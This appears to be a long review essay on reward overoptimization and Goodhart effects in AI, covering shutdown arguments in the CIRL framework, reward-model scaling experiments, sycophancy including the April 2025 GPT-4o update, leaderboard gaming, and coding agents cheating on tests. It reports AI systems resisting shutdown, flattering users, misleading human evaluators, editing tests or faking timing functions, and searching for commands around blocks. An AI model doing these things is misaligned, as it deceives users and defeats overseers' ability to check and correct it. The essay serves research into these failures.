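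If the AI's reasoning is sound, people would be better off letting it continue. But it may be confidently wrong, which is when they most need to be able to switch it off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people about that, but not about whether to make paperclips.

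*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests the idea on small games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a machine tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. In one game, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action gives at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In 5 per cent of games this loses 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the person can make up in the other games.

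Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action, switch the machine off if it disobeys, and average 0.9. But the loss returns if the machine can bypass the switch. Carey also tries compensating the machine for the reward it would lose by shutting down. A tiny loss or gain from avoiding the switch then determines whether the machine avoids it.

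Earlier theorems showed that a machine in this framework benefits people when it departs from their instructions, but only by assuming that its beliefs about the reward were correct. Designers could give the machine some doubt about its own code, including its plus and minus signs, but Carey argues that it would need doubts about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. Checking how well the machine predicts people isn't enough either, because a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may count every prediction as correct and then always perform the bad one. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that keeps working when the rest of the system is wrong.

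### If there is no true goal

These arguments assume that there is a true goal that the agent can be right or wrong about. In experiments, researchers can choose the true goal themselves, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward. The assumption may fail for human values. Demski says that without a true utility function, it isn't clear how to even ask how well an agent is doing.

Many different values fit the same behaviour, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the underdetermination problem. A person who smokes every day and says she wants to quit might value cigarettes more than her health, or she might value her health and be addicted. Perhaps one description is right and the evidence is insufficient to identify it, but Steiner, in the series of forum posts *Reducing Goodhart*, doubts that there is always a single right description, because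 people's values depend on how one models them and several models can be reasonable.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values are about things in their own picture of the world. An AI might ask someone to rank two possible worlds from photographs that don't show the genocide taking place in one of them. The person would rank the worlds equally, despite strongly preferring the one without genocide. Here the goal is definite and the photographs are a poor proxy. But people also care about things that may have no counterpart in a more accurate picture of the world. Someone may want her ancestors' spirits to be at peace. If there are no spirits, an AI can't find out whether they are at peace, and it isn't obvious what would count as fulfilling her wish.

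Groups add a further problem even if each member's values are definite. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on long-standing work in economics to argue that people's assessments of their own welfare don't add up to one coherent goal for society. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that judgement will conflict with some people's values.

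### What overoptimization could still mean

A news app might select stories to maximize a proxy, the number its reader opens. Overoptimization requires the proxy to rise while the goal falls, so if there is no definite goal, something else has to take the goal's place.

One option is to define the goal as what the reader would want after ideal reflection, with more information and more time to think. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a version of this for humanity as a whole. The app is then overoptimizing, in the usual sense, once further gains in opened stories make her day worse by the standards she would reach. But reflection may not lead to a single set of standards. If she would reach one view by talking to her family first and another by reading philosophy first, the app may be overoptimizing by one but not the other. Nobody can observe the result of ideal reflection,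 so developers would have to work with an estimate, which is a new proxy. Armstrong expects that people with enough time would keep thinking of new objections to extrapolated volition, and suggests that the process would have to look for those objections itself.

Steiner prefers to compare several models of a person without treating any of them as the true one. One model of the reader might use what she opens, another what she says each evening about whether the time was well spent, and a third the limits she set when she installed the app. Suppose the first 20 minutes a day are good under all three models, her evening verdict gets worse after that, and her limits rule out anything beyond 40. After 40 minutes the app is clearly overoptimizing, because more reading is good only under the model it optimizes. Between 20 and 40 the models give conflicting results, and there may be no further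 fact about whether she is reading too much. This fits Steiner's view that pushing the world to look extremely good under one interpretation of human values often makes it bad under others.

Developers can measure this version, which is an advantage, but the result depends on which models they include. Under a sufficiently strange model, almost anything would be objectionable. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner challenges anyone looking for people's true values to explain how their method models humans and to compare it with reasonable alternatives. Averaging the models would look like Armstrong's method, but the weights would be terms of a compromise rather than probabilities of being right, so evidence alone couldn't settle them.

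We can also judge how a system makes decisions without first ranking the outcomes. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes that AI should learn norms, meaning standards of correct behaviour. He regards norms as the product of complicated negotiation between people, so they need not come from maximizing anyone's preferences. For the news app, relevant norms might be to respect the reader's settings and not to exploit her tiredness. Demski also wants people to be able to correct a system's reasoning as well as its conclusions, without treating any single piece of feedback as final.

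Contract law already works partly in this way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but courts and customs can supply the missing terms. A court can decide that someone has broken a contract without a complete list of what both parties value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to draw on similar outside standards where their rewards are incomplete.

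If only the process counts, overoptimization in the usual sense has no definition, because there is no ranking of outcomes by which the system could make things worse. A narrower definition is possible if developers turn the norms into a score. The system overoptimizes that score when the score rises while people who understand the norms, and can see what the system is doing, would increasingly object. Their judgement can change as the norms do, so the same behaviour might count as overoptimization one year and not the next. A system could also follow every norm and still cause something terrible, and people would need some view about outcomes to call that a failure.

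## Experiments on learned and hand-written rewards

Researchers who choose the goal themselves can track both its score and the proxy's during optimization. Gao and colleagues established this approach in 2022 with their gold reward.

### The gold-reward experiment

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. A language model wrote pairs of replies to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers always labeled the reply with the higher gold score as the better one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

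As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the average gain in gold score was close to

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score climbs and b how soon it turns down. Nobody derived these formulas from theory, and the second can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The first passed a fair test, though. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

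The formulas also show how far optimization can go past the peak before the whole gain is lost. For best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at twice the d of the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Few developers would draw that many samples for one reply. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, but a developer can reach that point just by training longer.

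### What changed the curve

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* hardly changed with proxy size, so almost all the improvement came from a smaller *b*. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons made a difference, but training on the same ones four times did not.

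A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better replies than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. If more capable models were better at finding a proxy's errors, the larger model's gold score should have peaked at a lower divergence. This is weak evidence against that idea, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and thought neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward.

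A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far training went, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score, and that extremal Goodhart explains most of the gold score's later fall. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, and measurements of other reward models give little evidence that heavy-tailed errors cause it. The experiment didn't test the mechanisms separately, so the paper's explanation remains an interpretation.

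### When the goal is also a model

Gao and colleagues print the winning replies to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Replies drawn | Subject of the winning reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer is a sponge. The experiment was meant to reveal errors like the proxy's higher score for a tornado. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's own measure, drawing 30,000 replies worked better than drawing 10.

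The method's main weakness is that it uses the gold model in place of human judgment. A falling gold score shows that the proxy and the gold model no longer agree, but people might have noticed a decline earlier, later or not at all. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that people wouldn't make, and the experiment would then make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

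### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization lets developers train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, so that the reward equals β times the log of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its base probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train the model by raising the ratio for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

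In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this method and two variants. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged the summaries against ones from the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the models' summaries won more often at first and then less often. With weak penalties, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

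The smallest model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest hardly declined at all under one of the variants. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which larger proxies held up better but the language model's size made little difference. Here one network is both the language model and the proxy, so a larger language model is also a larger proxy.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the rise and fall more than either formula.

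The cause of the decline is less obvious here, because these methods never use a reward model to score unfamiliar replies. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the training problem has too few constraints. Each comparison constrains only the relative probability of two replies, so the model can satisfy it while shifting probability to replies that nobody has compared. Length explained only part of the problem, since the rise and fall remained after a correction for length.

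Among models of the same size, how accurately a model's implied rewards matched the preferences in the data barely predicted the quality of its summaries, so developers could not use that accuracy as a warning sign of poor summaries.

### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but the constants in their formulas didn't follow a clear pattern as the data grew. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule. Their two limits on the gain in gold reward combine into

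σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

As before, K is the cap on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of replies that suit a given prompt. A larger p means comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for another.

The part of the formula that depends on the data comes from counting replies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The most a policy can do is find the best of the 2pM suitable replies, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for cases where none of the compared replies suits the prompt.

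With enough data and a large enough K, a policy can come within a factor of √2 of the limit. People compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) replies, which gives a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked reply that suits the prompt.

The useful amount of optimization therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. The table assumes p = 0.1.

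| Comparisons (M) | Useful KL divergence | Equivalent best-of-n | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.8 nats | about 330 | 3.1σ |
| 300,000 | 11.0 nats | about 160,000 | 4.7σ |

Logarithmic growth still allows the useful number of samples in best-of-n to grow in proportion to the data, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly the logarithm of n. However, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about half.

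Optimizing a proxy beyond the point where it helps isn't necessarily harmful. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reply's gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy reward, so allowing more KL divergence can't lower the gold reward. Further optimization can do harm only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the data allow, as trained reward models sometimes are.

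To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts as the number grew. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. They also tried weighting the same replies by the exponential of their proxy scores, to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty.

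With error-free labels, curves based on √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in those peaks. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the figure was 99.2 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57 per cent for a straight line in M. But a curve based on log M reached 99.0 per cent. It is hard to tell apart from the √(log M) curve because, when the two are matched at both ends of this range of M, they differ by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise.

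The larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly. When random errors reversed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to around 95 or 96 per cent, and log M did very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiment gives good evidence that extra data brings steeply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

These fits also describe how high the gold reward gets, so they don't directly test the advice about how far to optimize. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, the gold reward is again a model, and Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies. They list human preferences and real policy training as next steps.

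### Hand-written rewards and sudden changes

Researchers can give a hand-written reward a particular flaw and observe how an agent responds, whereas they don't choose the errors of a learned reward model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. Some put the wrong weights on the right considerations, some replaced one consideration with another, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network.

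In one set of experiments, agents were trained with neural networks of different sizes. In five of nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward, usually while scoring higher on the proxy. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once networks reached a certain size.

In one traffic task, the network controls some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward favours short journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic a little, while larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. Average speed rises because most cars are already on the highway and can keep moving fast, but the people on the ramp never reach their destinations.

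Whether two of the other cases count as failures depends more on how the goal is defined. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and had fewer patients in intensive care and lighter restrictions on average. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward includes the political cost of acting before the public can see the danger. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This is a failure only because the true reward is the patient's expected costs, including hospital visits.

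Greater capability didn't always lower the true reward. One Atari proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, though some agents found a bug that kept the plane safe by stopping it at the start of the level. With another Atari proxy, larger networks caused no decline in the true reward, but longer training did. The count of five failures in nine therefore depends partly on how one increases capability.

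Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true reward were positively correlated in nearly every task, including several where the true reward fell. They also tested whether a detector could spot bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

These sudden drops may be compatible with Gao and colleagues' smooth curves. An agent that discovers the advantage of blocking the ramp can change its whole way of driving at once. The gold score in the riddle also moved abruptly, from 0.48 with 10 replies to −0.15 with 30, and such jumps disappear in an average over many prompts. If this explains the difference, a smooth average curve is a poor guide to when a system will start failing at a particular task.

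In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on a hand-written reward. The model had to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but the reward counted only citations, legal jargon and length. This proxy reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent (chance) to 7.2 per cent.

Most of that fall came from missing answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and it was instructed to put its answer at the end. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so the model filled the space and usually got cut off before answering. It gave a properly formatted answer 90 per cent of the time before training and 11 per cent afterwards. The answers it still gave were right 66 per cent of the time, up from 56, though there were only about 35 of them.

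As with the clinic's hours, the harm came from competition for a scarce resource, here tokens. A longer token limit might have removed much of the harm, but Sahoo and Shenk haven't yet tested this. The size of the harm also depends on how bad a missing answer is. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average falls only from 0.10 to 0.03. The experiment used only one model size, so we can't tell from it whether more capable models would cross a threshold.

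### Exact and learned checkers

For some goals, a developer can run a program and check whether its output is right instead of relying on a model's prediction. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared the two approaches on small arithmetic programs made from six operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. The goal was to match as many as possible of eight input–output pairs. The exact checker ran each program. The learned checker, trained on 1,000 examples for each task, predicted a program's score from its length and which operations it contained.

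A randomly chosen program scored 0.08 on average. Selecting the best of n programs by running them improved the score at every step, reaching 0.83 at n = 2,048. When the learned checker was used to select instead, the predicted score also kept rising, but the real score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 by n = 2,048. The extra selection lost nearly all of the gain, though the result was still slightly better than a random program.

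The collapse didn't recur in a larger version of the experiment, with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs. Reddy M and Karmakar had written down in advance that a weak learned checker would collapse again. Instead, its real score levelled off, going from 0.191 at n = 256 to 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference small enough to be chance. A stronger learned checker was still improving at n = 4,096, but at that point the weak checker achieved only 32 per cent of the exact checker's score, and the strong one 59 per cent.

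Two Claude models also judged Python programs without running them. As n rose from 2 to 32 on one set of problems, the weaker judge's results fell from 84 to 73 per cent of what running the tests would have achieved. The stronger judge's fell from 86 to 82 per cent, which could be due to chance. Because these percentages are relative to running the tests, the declines mean that the judges missed more of the available improvement as n grew, not that the chosen programs got worse.

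Correlation with the goal predicted these results poorly. If errors are normally distributed, a checker should achieve a share of the possible gain equal to its correlation with the goal. The weak learned checker had a correlation of about 0.50 but achieved 32 per cent of exact checking's score, while language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74 per cent at n = 32. The result depends on whether a checker ranks the very best candidates correctly, and an overall correlation can overstate or understate how well it does this.

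Reinforcement learning against a fixed learned checker did more damage than selection among ready-made programs. The checker's score rose while the score from running the programs fell by 90 per cent. When Reddy M and Karmakar kept retraining the same checker on a small stream of real test results, the final score from running the programs was six times as high as with the fixed checker.

Exact checking has an advantage in these experiments it often lacks elsewhere, because the researchers defined the goal as passing the check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that real checkers usually cover only part of what people want. If a checker tests only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a valid proof. Similarly, a program that passes all eight of a checker's test cases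 gets full marks even if it would fail on a ninth.

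## Human approval as the measure

No program can check whether advice is wise or an explanation is clear, so developers often use people's approval as the measure. But people can judge only what they notice and understand, so a system optimized for approval can gain it by doing better work or by making its work look better. At first, better work usually looks better too, because the system makes obvious mistakes and people mark them down. Once those mistakes are gone, improving the work gets harder, and improving its appearance may be the easier way to raise the score.

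With more time, the judge would recognize some of the resulting errors. Someone who accepts an answer because of an invented quotation would change her mind if she looked it up. Other outcomes are beyond the judge's ability to evaluate. Most patients couldn't tell whether a treatment plan was the best one available, however long they studied it.

In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people to pick the better of two short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on a flat screen. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that made depth easier to see. The judges' mistake was easy to correct, since a second camera angle would also have exposed it.

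### Answers that convince without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the story had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one.

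The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built from general human preferences and one from judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
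| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness wasn't the cause. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that often passed the evaluators' own tests. People would admit these errors on reflection, because the answer key for the stories came from people with no time limit.

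The experiment is weaker evidence than these numbers make it appear. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog. They found that the training program cut off each story so early that about 87 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and isn't penalised for wrong answers, so it can only learn to give answers that sound correct.

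They re-ran the general-reward setting with a newer language model, the full stories and a few other changes, including new prompts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They attribute all of the original reward hacking to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too. They didn't repeat the human study or re-run the other two settings.

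Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argue that other developers also cut texts short, and that real judges don't have time to check long references. The point about judges is fair, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should have to answer without seeing the story. The critique weakens the programming result less. Cutting affected only about a third of those prompts, and the critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

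### Sycophancy

Approval may be easier to win from a user who has already stated an opinion. Sycophancy is pleasing the user by agreeing when the situation calls for a correction. A common explanation is that people prefer replies that agree with them, so reward models learn to favour agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right.

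The results for mistaken claims about morals or relationships varied widely by dataset. The more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. It trailed by 2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, with annotators from five countries. Whether human feedback rewards flattery seems to depend a lot on who gives the feedback and what the researchers ask them to do.

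Training can amplify even a modest preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if replies agreeing with a false belief score higher on average than replies correcting it, weak optimization makes agreement more common. Strong optimization depends more on the highest scores than on the average, so it can have the opposite effect.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it 20 per cent of the time. Every correction scores 1. Agreeing replies usually score 0, but one in a hundred is so charming that it scores 4. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β then behaves like this:

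| Penalty weight (β) | Average proxy score | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.81 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 12% |
| 1/2 | 2.47 | 51% |
| 1/3 | 3.86 | 95% |

As optimization increases, the proxy score keeps rising, but the replies first contain more corrections and then become almost entirely flattery. These numbers are only an illustration, but Shapira and colleagues report that gaps in reward between agreeing and correcting replies were common in their experiments and changed behaviour in every configuration tested.

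Sycophancy can also come from automated graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model against graders whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

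Putting a user's profile just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models. This happened without further training, so it isn't itself a Goodhart effect, although earlier training may have made the models more likely to respond this way.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

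OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account of the update. Training already combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

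Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

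The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included the same kind of clicks that the new reward was based on. The final test in Texarkana had the same weakness. The expert testers relied on their own sense of how a good assistant behaves, and only their check gave any warning. OpenAI has since promised to block launches because of such judgements, even when the numbers look good.

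Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. In this episode, people seem to have approved of single replies but disliked the pattern once they saw more of it. OpenAI's accounts don't establish this, though, because the people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up.

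### Leaderboards based on votes

Votes also determine how models rank in public. Chatbot Arena calculates a score for each model from its visitors' choices, and developers advertise high scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions privately and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

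The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, as in the optimizer's curse. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model in Arena, and they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena's operators object in *Our Response* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is just noise. That is true, but noise causes the inflation. If the margins of about 21 points are 95 per cent intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

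More votes reduce this effect. Arena estimates it at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it vanishes as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest much larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Both figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which Arena says the researchers chose arbitrarily.

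Real versions of a model also differ from one another, so private testing can find the one that voters like best. Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. This argument holds only if voters like what is best. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduces on his blog a statement by Arena's operators that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version it had customized for human preference. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

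Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers could train for the leaderboard. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. But, as Arena points out, a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human voters.

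Arena has promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. This would mostly deal with the noise in the scores, but it wouldn't stop developers from choosing versions that appeal to voters in ways that don't make them more useful.

### Whether capable systems outgrow their judges

Many people expect human approval to become a worse measure as AI improves, because systems will improve at looking right faster than people improve at checking. Wang and colleagues predict that reward hacking will worsen as models become more capable, but they present their explanation as a hypothesis.

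None of the evidence above tests this directly. A good test would give the same judges work from weaker and stronger systems after the same training for approval. Wen and colleagues used only one model size for each task. The GPT-4o episode followed a change in rewards, and users noticed the result within days. In the corrected version of the story experiment, a newer model that could read the whole story earned more reward by being right. Greater capability can therefore make approval easier to earn honestly, although any remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

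Outcomes that nobody can assess are especially difficult to study, because researchers need to know the right answer to grade the judges. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers and then limit the judges' time or information. They learn how people handle questions that are slightly too hard for them, but much less about how people handle questions that nobody can answer.

Debate can help judges choose the right answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested it using stories from the same collection as Wen and colleagues. Two language models argued for opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't read the story, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, perhaps because an opponent could expose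 each false argument.

Another approach is to train a model to criticize other models' work, as McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did for code in 2024. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker language models as judges. On tasks where the debaters had no extra information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisted judging hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind one would expect from training for approval. Critic models trained on people's ratings have the same weakness,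 because a critique can also earn approval by sounding right.

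## Frontier AI agents and the scores used to judge them

Developers use automatic tests of code both to train AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files) and to measure what the agents can do. Although these tests seem to avoid the weaknesses of human approval, the access an agent needs to fix a bug often lets it change the test too.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described several cases of AI models cheating in June 2025. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) recount one in *ImpossibleBench*, in which OpenAI's o3 altered the function that measures time to trick the scoring program. METR also tried asking a model not to cheat, and Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts with the original instructions, and also in 80 per cent when METR added "Please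 do not cheat." The rate was 95 per cent when METR asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, and 70 per cent when it said that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers. All the figures are multiples of 5, which would be consistent with about 20 attempts per wording, so the differences between them may be due to chance, but no wording came close to stopping the cheating.

### Tests that no honest answer can pass

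A score alone usually can't show whether an agent cheated. Zhong and colleagues solved this by taking problems from existing coding benchmarks and making the tests contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 4, for example, a test might check for 5. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any score above zero came from cheating.

ImpossibleBench changed one expected value in each problem's tests, so that a correct solution would fail. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 per cent of the short programming exercises but 76 per cent of the repairs to real software. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or programs that counted how often the test had called them and varied their answers with the count.

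In a version of the short exercises with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under the loosest instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the matching software repairs, strict instructions only reduced the rate from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting the agent hand the task to a human lowered that rate to 9 per cent, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. These measures may have worked better than "Please do not cheat" because they gave the agent something else to do, but the models and tasks also differed.

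Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also worsened honest performance on the original problems. The agents may still have tried to cheat. Rogero mentions that when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, their agents looked for other commands to get around the block.

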